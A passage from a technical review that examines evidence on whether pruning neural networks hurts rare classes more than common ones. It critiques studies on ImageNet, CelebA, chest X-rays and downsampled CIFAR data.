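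In Feldman's model, each class is made up of subpopulations, and a network can't reliably label members of a subpopulation until it has been trained on at least one of them. Some subpopulations appear only once among the n training examples. Memorizing that one example improves accuracy if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all cases, because similar cases will turn up again, but it barely helps if the subpopulation is far rarer. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these two situations, so the best strategy is to memorize every such example.

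In long-tailed data, failing to fit rare training examples raises the error rate considerably. Feldman calculates the increase for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the lowest possible.

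The link to pruning is capacity. Fitting an example that the rest of the data doesn't predict usually requires a more complex model, so Feldman counts model compression among the techniques that limit memorization. To show how this could affect groups differently, he works out the cost of capping every memorization score at 0.5 in three learning problems with ten classes:

| Training examples | Subpopulations | Examples per subpopulation | Lowest possible error | Added error from the cap |
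|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 2 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a dataset combines the first two problems, the smaller group makes up a sixth of the data, and the same cap harms it more than twice as much as the larger group. This is the clearest theoretical case for the hypothesis. But the third problem has as many examples as the first, and the cap harms it twice as much because its examples are spread over five times as many subpopulations. Variety therefore matters as well as number, and a common class with many unusual members may need much more memorization than a rare class whose members all look alike.

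Feldman and Zhang tested part of this account by training 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet. About 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of randomly chosen images. They also found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, that depended strongly on at least one memorized training image of the same class, and 1,298 of these depended on only one. Memorization is therefore useful in practice. But the memorized ImageNet images are atypical images, not members of rare classes, and Feldman and Zhang didn't prune any of the networks.

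*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features, which memorized examples can also help a network handle. If so, forgetting a rare example could reduce accuracy beyond its own subpopulation. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far the proofs that memorization is necessary apply to more typical datasets. Pruning also may not impose anything like Feldman's cap, since a network that keeps millions of weights may still have enough capacity to memorize all its rare examples.

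### Do compressed networks lose what they memorized?

Dam, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of the Long Tail on Neural Network Compression*, tested whether compression erases memorized examples. If it does, the test images whose predicted labels change after compression should be the ones that depended most on particular training images. The researchers trained networks of four designs on CIFAR-10, 100 times each, leaving out a random 30% of the training images each time. From these runs they estimated each training image's influence on each test image, which is how much including the training image changes the test image's chance of being labeled correctly.

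Dam and colleagues then compressed one of the designs, ResNet-56, with a method that removes weights in groups, using several different loss functions. For each loss function, they averaged the influence of all the training images on each test image, and used a t-test to compare the test images that changed label with those that didn't. The images that changed label had a higher average influence under every loss function, but the difference reached p ≤ 0.05 for only two. They call this positive evidence.

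This is weak evidence for the memorization account. With 100 runs, the estimated influence of one image on another has a standard error of up to 0.11, compared with 0.017 for the 4,000 runs that Feldman and Zhang used on CIFAR-100. Averaging over the training set dilutes the effect the study was looking for, since a training image that raises the chance of a correct label by 50 percentage points adds only 0.00001 to an average over 50,000 images. Averaging also cancels most of the signal, because each run that labels a test image correctly raises the estimated influence of the training images it used and lowers that of the images it left out, and these changes nearly offset each other over the whole training set.

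As with ImageNet, even a strong result would have been about atypical images, not rare classes. Images near the decision boundary could also produce the same pattern without memorization, because their predicted labels change easily when either the training set or the network changes.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) studied networks that sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The minority groups are birds on an unusual background, such as a waterbird on land. Setting the two neurons with the largest gradients to zero shifted training accuracy by up to 11.96% in a minority group and hardly at all in the majority groups. This suggests that a few neurons can hold much of what a network has memorized about a small group. But these groups are rare subgroups within classes, not rare classes, and the researchers chose the neurons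 by their gradients. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it may leave those neurons intact.

### Do rare classes have smaller weights?

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so its effect on a rare class depends partly on how large that class's weights are. In the last layer, each class has its own weights, and *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) notes that several earlier studies found that frequent classes tend to have larger ones. Pruning the whole layer with one threshold will therefore tend to remove more of the rare classes' weights. In extreme imbalance, the rare classes' last-layer weights become indistinguishable from one another. The network then can't tell those classes apart even before pruning, so pruning can lower their recall only slightly.

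*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a hidden layer. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels by making its outputs similar for two versions of the same image and different for different images. The paper proves that, in a simplified network, how strongly a neuron represents a feature scales with the feature's frequency relative to the most common one. A feature a tenth as frequent gets weights roughly a tenth the size, and fewer neurons specialize in it. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights therefore removes the rare features first.

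Liao and colleagues use this effect to help rare features. At each training step they switch off the smallest neurons while computing the network's output, then update all the weights, including those of the switched-off neurons. The loss rises on examples with rare features, so those examples influence the updates more, and the rare features eventually become about as strong as the common ones. On a version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 54.9%, and the gap between the largest fifth of the classes and the smallest fifth narrowed from 7.1 points to 4.4. On CIFAR-10 with the same ratio, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 81.3%, but the gap hardly changed.

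The finished network keeps all its weights, so these gains don't show that ordinary pruning helps rare classes. The proof suggests that pruning hurts them, since the method works only because the network does worse on rare features while their neurons are switched off. But the proof assumes that pruning removes so few neurons that all of them represent the rare feature. At 90% sparsity, pruning would also remove many neurons that represent common features, and the theory doesn't establish which classes would then suffer more.

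## Do rare classes lose more in existing datasets?

Researchers have pruned networks trained on everyday photographs, celebrity portraits, handwriting and medical images, and compared how much performance each class lost. The most cited results come from ImageNet, whose classes are all of similar size, so they can't show how rarity affects that loss. The strongest evidence that rare classes lose more comes from datasets of chest X-rays and skin photographs, in which the largest class has more than fifty times as many images as the smallest.

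### Uneven damage on ImageNet

An early comparison of classes is by Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *Selective Brain Damage*, a paper they later revised and renamed *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, removing the smallest weights gradually during training, and used Welch's t-test to find the classes whose recall had shifted relative to overall accuracy. For comparison, they also quantized dense networks, which means storing each weight with fewer bits instead of removing any. The revised paper gives these counts:

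| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant shift, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 |

About 50 classes would pass the test by chance, so the damage is clearly uneven from 50% sparsity upward. Quantization also reduced accuracy less than pruning did, so its lower counts don't show that it affects classes more evenly. At 30% sparsity, pruning gave the same accuracy as fixed-point quantization (76.46%) and shifted fewer classes.

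The shifts include gains as well as losses, and the first version of the paper, whose counts are slightly lower, reports them separately. At 90% sparsity, 337 classes improved relative to overall accuracy and 245 declined relative to it. Overall accuracy fell by 4.1 points, while recall fell by 16.9 points for "muzzle" and rose by 4.7 points for "CD player". Relative gains outnumbered relative losses at every sparsity, so a minority of classes with large losses account for much of the decline.

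The classes in that minority aren't rare. ImageNet's training set has between 732 and 1,300 images of every class, an imbalance ratio of less than 2. *LIFT+* (2025), a paper on training with long-tailed data, counts a class as head if it has more than 100 images and as tail if it has fewer than 20, so every ImageNet class is a head class by its thresholds. Hooker and colleagues used the full dataset rather than ImageNet-LT, a thinned-out version for long-tail research with 1,280 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They also tested CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equal in size, and found one significant class each at 30% and 50% sparsity, none at 70% and two at 90%.

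### What the most affected images look like

Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual images for which the label predicted most often differed between the 30 dense and the 30 pruned networks. Among the 50,000 ImageNet test images, they found 1,819 such images at 30% sparsity and 5,136 at 90%.

To help find out what these images have in common, 85 volunteers examined a shuffled sample of 1,230 images, half of which had changed label, without knowing which ones had changed. They judged whether the given label was accurate, whether the image showed a single object, whether that object was typical of its class, and whether the image was blurred or corrupted. They also noted abstract depictions, such as paintings, and images whose competing labels were close in meaning. Images that changed label were more likely to have a wrong label, show several objects, be of poor quality, be abstract,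 or require a fine distinction between similar classes.

These are features of single images, and no question concerned the size of the class. The dense networks were already less accurate on the images whose most frequent label changed at 90% sparsity, labeling 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% of the others. Some of the changes may therefore reflect little more than near-ties, since a slight shift is enough to change the most frequent label when 30 networks are almost evenly split on an image.

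Later papers often describe these results in terms of rarity. Biswas cites the 2019 and 2020 papers together for the claim that losses "concentrate on rare and hard cases", although only the 2020 paper measures losses in a group selected for being rare. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* cites the 2019 paper for the opposite finding, that pruning can help a network predict rare and atypical examples, and then equates those examples with minority groups.

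### Blond men in CelebA

In their 2020 paper, Hooker and colleagues turned to subgroups that really are rare. For the CelebA hair-color task, they trained ResNet-18 and pruned up to 99% of its weights during training. At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy had fallen only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The errors in each group, averaged over ten networks, changed as follows:

| Error | Dense network | 95% sparsity | Rise in points | Relative rise |
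|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling non-blond men blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 0.46 | 50% |
| Labeling other non-blond people blond | 4.12% | 4.39% | 0.27 | 6% |
| Missing blond men | 62.65% | 67.92% | 5.27 | 8% |
| Missing other blond people | 19.09% | 26.78% | 7.69 | 40% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the 50% rise among men, link it to the scarcity of blond men in the training images, and conclude that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes". But that error affects non-blond men, who make up about 38% of the test images, judging by the reported error rates. The rate of this error doubled among older men, from 1.12% to 2.25%, but rose only from 0.81% to 0.86% among young men.

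The other kind of error affects the rare group, blond men, when the network fails to identify them as blond. Recall on blond men fell from 37.4% to 32.1%, and on other blond people from 80.9% to 73.2%. Blond men lost fewer points (5.3 against 7.7) but a larger fraction of their original recall (14% against 10%). As in the invented example of a common class at 90% and a rare one at 40%, which group lost more depends on the measure. CelebA supports the hypothesis for this rare subgroup only if loss is measured as the relative drop.

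Hooker and colleagues also found that the less common an attribute was in the training images, the more it tended to be overrepresented among the photographs whose predicted label changed after pruning. This links rarity to instability, but a changed prediction can also be a correction.

### A regression on more than 100,000 networks

Paganini studied the question statistically in 2020, using 120,906 networks of four designs: LeNet, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet-18. The networks were trained to classify small images from eight datasets, mostly of handwritten characters, clothing and everyday objects. Paganini pruned them in up to 20 rounds with seven techniques, some of which removed individual weights while others removed whole channels. After each round, the surviving weights either kept their values or were reset to their initial values, and training resumed.

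Paganini then fitted a linear regression, which predicts a class's recall in the pruned network from a weighted sum of other quantities. These include sparsity, dense recall, the visual complexity of the class's images, and which dataset, network and pruning technique produced the result. The quantity that matters for the hypothesis is

r = (the class's share of the training images) − (the average share of a class).

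In a dataset of ten classes, the average share is 10%, so a class with 9% of the images has r = −0.01. The fitted coefficient of r is 1.243, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.20 to 1.29. The regression therefore predicts that the pruned network's recall will be 1.2 percentage points lower on this class than on an otherwise identical class of average size. Paganini concludes from this that pruning affects underrepresented classes more severely.

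The regression's terms together account for about three quarters of the variation in recall (adjusted R² = 0.753). Most of these terms have nothing to do with class size, and a regression without r could have almost the same R², so the figure isn't evidence about rarity.

Class frequency varies little in most of the datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST have classes of equal size, apart from small differences because Paganini sets aside a random fifth of the training images. MNIST and QMNIST, which contain handwritten digits, are nearly balanced. Only EMNIST, with 62 classes of letters and digits, and SVHN, with photographs of house numbers, are clearly uneven. In SVHN, the most common digit appears about three times as often as the least common. The coefficient must therefore depend largely on EMNIST and SVHN, and many of EMNIST's rarer classes are letters that look alike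 in upper and lower case.

Measuring imbalance as a difference between shares can also give severe and mild imbalance the same value when datasets have different numbers of classes. In EMNIST the average share is only 1.6%, so a class with a tenth of the average number of images has r = −0.0145, and the regression predicts a penalty of 1.8 points. In a ten-class dataset, a class only 15% smaller than average has almost the same r and predicted penalty. A ratio or a logarithm of class size would distinguish the two.

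The sample is also much smaller than it looks. The regression uses 949,298 observations, each one class in one pruned network, but they come from only 212 distinct classes. (QMNIST was evidently left out, since the regression has no term for it.) The same digit appears thousands of times, in successive rounds of pruning the same network and in many similar networks. Paganini's standard errors allow for correlation between observations up to three rows apart in the data. The Durbin–Watson statistic is 0.914, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between neighboring errors; a value of 2 would imply none. Correlations that extend beyond three rows would make the true confidence interval wider than the reported one.

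The regression also can't confirm Paganini's statement that performance deteriorates more on underrepresented classes as sparsity increases. If pruning harms rare classes most, the gap between rare and common classes should widen as more weights are removed. A regression can test this with an interaction term, such as r multiplied by sparsity. Paganini's fitted table has interaction terms between sparsity and the dataset, the pruning technique and dense recall, but none between sparsity and r. The predicted penalty for a small class is therefore the same at 20% sparsity as at 99%.

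The coefficient is still some evidence about pruning, because the regression also adjusts for dense recall. Among classes that were recognized about equally well before pruning, the smaller ones had lower recall afterwards. But dense recall from a single network is a noisy measure, so adjusting for it removes only part of the initial difference between classes. Some of the apparent effect of pruning may already have been present in the dense networks.

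Paganini's QMNIST results show that pruning damage can vary widely even when classes are similar in size. At about 98.6% sparsity, average accuracy had fallen from 97% to 78%. The most common digit, 1, had the highest recall before pruning, while the least common, 5, had the lowest and dropped noticeably. But the two differ little in frequency, and a 5 may be harder to read than a 1. The damage varied even more between writers. In one network, accuracy on one person's digits fell from 100% to 47.7%, although that person wrote the same ten digits as everyone else. Accuracy tended to fall more on strongly tilted handwriting.

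### Chest X-rays

Medical images allow a more direct test because some classes have hundreds of times more images than others. In 2023, Holste and colleagues used two chest X-ray collections, NIH-CXR-LT, with 112,120 images and 20 classes, and MIMIC-CXR-LT, with 257,018 images and 19 classes. The number of training images per class ranges from under 100 to over 70,000. For each collection, they trained a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet thirty times, then removed the smallest weights across the whole network without retraining.

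Average precision, averaged over the classes, didn't fall significantly until 65% sparsity on the NIH images and 60% on the MIMIC images. After that it fell steeply. Holste and colleagues then compared class frequency with two measures of damage, using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Correlation of class frequency with | NIH-CXR-LT | MIMIC-CXR-LT |
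|---|---|---|
| The first sparsity at which average precision is down 20% | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| The relative change in average precision at 95% sparsity | 0.75 | 0.75 |

All four correlations are statistically significant, and in all of them rarer diseases lose more. They reach a 20% loss at lower sparsity than common diseases, and at 95% sparsity they have lost a larger fraction of their average precision. This was the first strong evidence for the hypothesis from naturally long-tailed data.

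Using thirty networks per dataset gives a more precise estimate of each class's loss, but it doesn't add classes. With only 20 classes, an observed correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.84. The second collection is only a partly independent test because the two cover mostly the same diseases. If a rare disease is hard to see on an X-ray for reasons unrelated to its rarity, it will be hard to see in both.

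Average precision's bias toward larger relative losses in rare classes also affects the 20% threshold. In the earlier example, "No Finding" starts at 0.60, where guessing would give 0.38, and a calcified aorta starts at 0.10, where guessing would give 0.003. To lose 20%, "No Finding" must fall by 0.12, which is more than half of its advantage over guessing. The calcified aorta need only fall by 0.02, about a fifth of its advantage. If pruning removed the same fraction of each class's advantage, the rare class would reach the threshold much sooner. This bias matters mainly for the few most common classes, since guessing gives nearly zero for the rest, so it is unlikely to explain a correlation as high as 0.93 across 19 classes.

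### Diseases that appear together

An X-ray can show several diseases at once, and Holste and colleagues found that this also affects how classes respond to pruning. For each class, they plotted the relative change in average precision at every sparsity, then measured the distance between two classes' curves by the mean squared difference. On the NIH images, this distance tended to be larger for diseases whose frequencies differed more (ρ = 0.64) and smaller for diseases that appeared together more often (ρ = −0.47).

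They then fitted an equation for this distance:

distance = 0.27 + 0.21 D − 0.05 S − 0.31 D × S

D is the difference between the logarithms of the two frequencies. S is the fourth root of the overlap, which is the number of images showing both diseases divided by the number showing at least one. Each unit of D adds 0.21 − 0.31 S to the distance. For infiltration and hernia, which almost never appear together, S is 0.15 and each unit adds 0.16. For emphysema and pneumomediastinum, which overlap by about 2%, S is 0.37 and each unit adds 0.10. The distance between the curves for emphysema and pneumomediastinum was 0.18, compared with about 0.58 predicted from the difference in frequency alone.

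So frequency doesn't fully determine how a class responds to pruning, even in this dataset. A rare disease may be partly protected if it shares images, and perhaps visual features, with a more common one. But the distance is symmetric, so a small distance could also mean that the common disease declines as early as the rare one.

Holste and colleagues also repeated the search for affected images, selecting the 5% of NIH test images on which the dense networks and those pruned to 90% sparsity agreed least. The five rarest diseases were 3 to 15 times as common among these images as among the others, and images with four or more diseases were 3.2 times as common. Rare classes were therefore overrepresented among these images, which was not true of the ImageNet images that changed label. Six radiologists who examined 240 of the X-rays rated the affected ones slightly lower in quality and harder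 to diagnose, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Four pruning methods on two kinds of medical image

Holste and colleagues tested one network design and one pruning method, so their result could have been specific to either. In September 2026, Khalid and colleagues published a broader test on the NIH chest X-rays (imbalance ratio 507) and the ISIC-2019 skin photographs (imbalance ratio 54). They trained two designs, ResNet-50 with about 25.6 million weights and DenseNet-121 with 8 million, without compensating for the imbalance. They tested each combination of dataset, design and pruning method at 20 levels of sparsity from 0 to 95%, with three random seeds, for a total of 960 configurations.

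The four methods differ in which weights they remove and when. Khalid and colleagues applied magnitude pruning and random pruning after training and, like Holste and colleagues, did not retrain the networks afterward.

The other two methods prune before the network has learned the medical task. SNIP multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the loss would change without it. It then removes the weights for which this product has the smallest absolute value. GraSP uses second derivatives of the loss to choose weights whose removal will interfere least with later training. Khalid and colleagues calculated both methods' scores on networks trained only on ImageNet, pruned the networks, and then trained the remaining weights on the medical images.

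| Method | Training on medical images | Overall performance as sparsity rises | Near-zero gradients at 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Before pruning only | Holds up at first, then collapses | 99.1–100% |
| Random | Before pruning only | Collapses at low sparsity | 96.2–97.9% |
| SNIP | After pruning | Declines gradually | 30.0–76.2% |
| GraSP | After pruning | Drops at once, then declines slowly | 76.3–93.3% |

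The last column gives the percentage of gradients that are close to zero, as a range over both datasets and both designs. A gradient close to zero means that a class's score hardly responds to changes in the features that the network has detected in the image. In the dense networks, the range is 27.8% to 65.5%.

Khalid and colleagues found that, under all four methods, rarer classes generally reached a 20% loss of average precision at lower sparsity than common classes and had lost more at 95% sparsity. They describe the correlations with class frequency as consistently high across methods, datasets and designs, though the strength varies by method. SNIP preserved the classes best and even improved a few at low to moderate sparsity. Some classes departed from the trend, including under magnitude pruning at high sparsity. The researchers conclude that "long-tail forgetting" is a systematic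 consequence of pruning and doesn't depend on a particular algorithm.

The results for SNIP and GraSP are the most valuable part of this evidence. Rare classes do worse with these methods even though all of the training on medical images takes place after pruning. With magnitude and random pruning, the network is not trained after pruning, so further training might remove the harm to rare classes.

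A network pruned with SNIP also can't have "forgotten" hernias, because it lost its weights before it was trained on X-rays. It learned to recognize them less well than a separately trained dense network did. The theory of Tran and colleagues starts from a dense network that has finished training, so it doesn't cover this case. A shortage of capacity is a more natural explanation. Khalid and colleagues suggest a related one, which they didn't test directly. A network may represent frequent diseases in several redundant ways and rare ones in only a few, so removing weights is more likely to destroy something the network needs to recognize a rare disease.

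The results at 95% sparsity are weaker evidence for magnitude and random pruning than for SNIP. Average precision has collapsed by then and almost all the gradients are near zero, so these networks may be close to guessing. If they are, the measure alone would make rare classes look worse. The same concern applies to the correlations of 0.75 that Holste and colleagues found at 95% sparsity, also without retraining. The 20% threshold is also less informative for random pruning. If every class collapses within the first few five-point steps, many classes will share the same value, and the order of the others may depend on noise.

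The skin dataset adds a new kind of image but has only eight classes. With so few, Spearman's ρ must be at least 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.45 for twenty classes. The chest X-ray results for ResNet-50 under magnitude pruning essentially repeat the experiment by Holste and colleagues, with three runs instead of thirty. They show the same trend, which is reassuring, but they aren't a new test of the hypothesis.

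The most important gap is that Khalid and colleagues did not test the usual sequence of training, pruning and retraining. They tested only pruning after training without retraining, and pruning before training. They acknowledge that differences between the two pairs of methods reflect both which weights are pruned and when the network is trained. It is still unknown how much rare classes lose in these datasets when a trained network is pruned and then retrained.

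Khalid and colleagues also examined heat maps showing which parts of an image a prediction depends on. Pruning changed these maps, but the size of the change depended mainly on the method and did not differ consistently between head and tail classes. This could suggest that pruning affects the rare classes' predictions more than the features those predictions rely on. However, the analysis used only 500 test images per dataset, with each class in its natural proportion. Such a sample would contain about one X-ray of a calcified aorta and eight photographs of dermatofibroma, too few to reveal a difference.

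### Smaller and mixed effects in other recent tests

Other recent experiments with uneven datasets give less clear results. *TAP-Path* (Hasan, Yeafi and Islam, 2026) pruned Virchow2, a large network trained on microscope images of tissue, for a task with 32 types of cancer and a long-tailed distribution. They removed 8 of the network's 32 main blocks, or 25% of its weights, and trained a new output stage. The pruned network also discards 30% of the image patches partway through its calculation, which saves time but isn't pruning in the sense used here.

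Overall accuracy rose from 86.89% to 87.98%. Average recall on the quarter of classes with the fewest training images fell from 69.96% to 68.64%, with a standard deviation of 2.16 points over three output stages. The drop is smaller than the standard deviation, so this is close to a null result. The test was also mild, because Holste and colleagues found no significant overall decline below 60% sparsity. Hasan and colleagues measured recall on the rare classes using an output stage trained specifically to do well on them, so the ordinary one might have shown a larger loss.

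On ImageNet-LT, the training technique of Liao and colleagues appeared to have the opposite effect, shrinking the accuracy gap between head and tail classes from 8.47 points to 7.21. But the pruning was only temporary, as in their CIFAR experiments.

*Optimization of DNN-based HSI Segmentation FPGA-based SoC for ADS* (2025) describes a network for self-driving cars that labels each pixel of a street scene as road, road marks, vegetation, sky or other. Its developers removed whole channels and retrained the rest. They scored each class by intersection over union, the number of pixels correctly assigned to the class divided by the number that either belong to it or are assigned to it. With about 97% of the weights removed, no class's score had fallen. With 98% removed, the score for road marks, an underrepresented class, fell from 88.0% to 81.0%, while the score for road fell only from 97.7%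 to 96.6%.

When the developers pruned in two steps instead and removed 99% of the weights, road marks lost only 2 points and "other" lost 14. The class that lost the most therefore changed with the pruning procedure, although the class frequencies stayed the same. Besides frequency, road marks and "other" share a sensitivity to pruning in the network's first layers. The developers think this may be because those layers detect edges and shapes, which matter more for painted lines, vehicles and pedestrians than for large areas of road or sky.

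## What happens when classes are deliberately downsampled?

Existing datasets can show that rare classes lose more from pruning, but not that rarity is the reason, because the rare classes may also be the hard ones. In the chest X-rays that Holste and colleagues and later Khalid and colleagues used, hernia was rare in the training data for every network, so their results don't show how pruning would have affected it with thousands more examples. Downsampling, which means removing training examples of chosen classes, lets researchers test the effect of rarity directly. They can train one network with all of a class's images and another with most of them removed, then prune both and compare how much the class loses in each. Because the class is the same in both networks, its intrinsic difficulty can't explain the difference.

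No published study appears to have deliberately downsampled classes, pruned a network trained on the result, and reported recall for each class. The closest is *Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which pruned networks trained on a downsampled dataset but measured changes in their internal features instead of recall for each class. Other experiments changed the mix of groups within classes, or restricted the data only after the original training.

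### Why statistical adjustment isn't enough

Researchers who have only existing data can try to adjust for difficulty, as Paganini did using the dense network's recall and visual complexity. Paganini measured complexity by entropy, which depends only on how often each pixel value occurs. Shuffling an image's pixels leaves its entropy unchanged, so entropy can't capture whether a handwritten 5 looks like a 3.

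Dense recall captures more of a class's difficulty, but it also depends on rarity, since a network may recognize a class badly because it had few examples to learn from. Adjusting for dense recall can therefore remove part of the effect of rarity along with that of difficulty. Downsampling avoids this problem because the researcher decides which classes become rare. If the choice is random, the rare classes are on average no harder than the others.

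### Estimating the effect of rarity

Suppose pruning lowers a class's recall from 85% to 80% when the class is at full size, and from 55% to 40% when it is reduced. The extra damage due to rarity is

(55 − 40) − (85 − 80) = 15 − 5 = 10 points.

The network trained on the full-size class shows how much pruning harms this class without downsampling. Comparing only the two pruned networks would overstate the extra harm pruning does to the downsampled class, because 30 of the 40 points between them were already there before pruning.

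The relative drop also grows, from 6% to 27%, so both measures support the hypothesis in this example.

The estimate combines four recalls, each with its own error. If those errors are independent, the 10-point estimate has a standard error of about 2.8 points on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, which would raise the standard error to 8.8 points, so a study would have to average over many classes.

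The ten points cover every way rarity can increase the damage, including by making the class harder to recognize before pruning. To test whether rarity matters beyond that, a study would need to compare downsampled classes with full-size classes that had the same recall before pruning.

### Two ways to cut a dataset

One design cuts chosen classes by a fixed factor. For example, a researcher might reduce the trucks in CIFAR-10 from 5,000 images to 500 and leave the other nine classes alone. The training set shrinks by 9%, from 50,000 images to 45,500, so the other classes train under almost the same conditions. But this design tests only one level of rarity.

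The other design gives every class a different size, using an exponential profile. For ten classes and an imbalance ratio of 100, the sizes are

n = 5,000 × 100^(−k/9), for k = 0, 1, …, 9,

which gives about 5,000, 2,997, 1,797, 1,077, 646, 387, 232, 139, 83 and 50 images. Each class is 40% smaller than the one before it. *Class-Specific Branch Attention for Mitigating Gradient Interference under Class Imbalance* (2026) uses this version of CIFAR-10 and keeps the original, balanced test set.

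An exponential profile can show how damage changes across ten levels of rarity in a single network. However, it leaves only about 12,400 training images, a quarter of the original number, so the network has less data for learning edges, textures and other features that several classes share. Even the class that keeps all 5,000 images may become more fragile. A comparison with the full dataset therefore mixes the effect of a class's own size with the effect of the total number of training images.

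### What has to stay the same

If class sizes always follow the alphabetical order of the classes, airplanes keep 5,000 images and trucks keep 50 in every network. A larger loss for trucks after pruning could then be due to their small number of images or to something about trucks themselves. Using ten training sets and shifting the sizes by one class each time would separate these explanations, because every class would have every size exactly once.

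Jiang and colleagues show how much this matters, even before pruning. They drew five long-tailed subsets each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for each one a balanced subset with the same total number of images. They trained networks on these images without labels, using contrastive learning, then trained a final layer on the full labeled dataset. The table compares accuracy on the classes that were the most common third and the rarest third in the long-tailed subset:

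| Images used for the label-free training | Most common third | Rarest third | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 78.2% | 71.4% | 6.8 points |
| CIFAR-10, same classes, balanced | 82.9% | 77.5% | 5.4 points |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 50.1% | 43.4% | 6.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, same classes, balanced | 46.8% | 46.3% | 0.5 points |

The long-tailed gaps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are almost identical, at nearly seven points, but most of the CIFAR-10 gap exists even when no class is rare. Making classes rare adds only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.2 on CIFAR-100. Without the balanced subsets, a researcher would attribute the whole gap to rarity on both datasets. Five draws are evidently too few to even out the differences between ten classes, whereas a full rotation would remove them by design.

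Each combination also needs several random seeds, both for training and for choosing which images to keep. A class cut to 50 images could by chance keep 50 unusually clear ones. Every network should have the same balanced test set, sparsity and number of training steps. If researchers instead fix the number of passes through the data, a network trained on a quarter of the images gets only a quarter of the weight updates.

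Another control shrinks every class equally, to separate the effect of having few examples (scarcity) from the effect of having fewer than other classes (imbalance). Suppose pruning lowers recall on trucks by 5 points when all ten classes have 5,000 images, and by 15 points when only the truck class is cut to 500. If recall on trucks also falls by 15 points when every class has 500 images, scarcity alone accounts for the extra 10 points. If it falls by 7, scarcity accounts for 2 of the extra points and imbalance for the other 8.

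This control would also help test the proposed mechanisms. The gradient argument by Tran and colleagues depends on the relative sizes of the classes, so it gives no reason to expect trucks to be especially fragile when all classes shrink together. Feldman's account of memorization depends on the number of examples in each subpopulation, so it predicts more damage in every class.

Even in a well-controlled experiment, downsampling would create an artificial kind of rarity. Fifty images drawn at random from 5,000 truck images are a sparse sample of a varied class. A naturally rare class may be much more uniform and need fewer examples.

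### The closest test so far

In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues added pruning to contrastive learning. They passed one version of each training image through a dense network and another version through a copy with the 90% of weights smallest in magnitude removed, and trained the two to give similar outputs. At the start of each pass through the data, they chose again which weights to remove. The pruning was temporary and meant to improve the dense network, as in the method that Liao and colleagues later studied.

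In one analysis, they trained networks in this way on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. For each test image, they compared the features that the dense and pruned networks computed, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and falls as the lists diverge. They then counted how many of the 1% of test images whose features had changed most, about 100 of 10,000, came from the common, medium and rare thirds of the classes.

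The medium and rare classes supplied more of these images than the common ones. If class size made no difference, each third of the classes would supply about a third of the images. The rare classes' share tended to grow as training continued, while the common classes' share stayed low, especially near the end. The shares ranged from roughly 20% to 45%, so the effect was clear but moderate. With 100 images, each share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

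This is the best evidence from downsampling that rarity itself makes a class more sensitive to pruning. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because the three groups of CIFAR-100 classes were almost equally easy to recognize after training on the balanced subsets. But a large change in an image's features doesn't necessarily change the network's prediction, and the most affected 1% may not be typical of the rest. The networks were also trained alongside their own pruned copies, so an ordinary network might respond differently to pruning.

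Jiang and colleagues came close to a more direct test. They compared the accuracy of dense networks and pruned networks with 70% to 99% sparsity, all trained on one long-tailed subset of CIFAR-100. Above 70% sparsity, the pruned networks quickly fell behind. But they reported only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the rare classes fell behind sooner.

The training method offers some indirect evidence, because if pruning disturbs rare classes most, training a network to resist that disturbance should help those classes most. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose almost equally, by 8.7 points for the rare third of classes and 8.4 for the common third. On CIFAR-10, the rare third gained 4.9 points and the common third 8.3. But when the final layer was trained on only 1% of the labeled images, the rare third of CIFAR-10 gained 8.6 points and the common third only 0.5. The method also raised accuracy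 by 3.5 points on the full, balanced CIFAR-100, so it can help even when no class is rare.

### Changing the balance of CelebA

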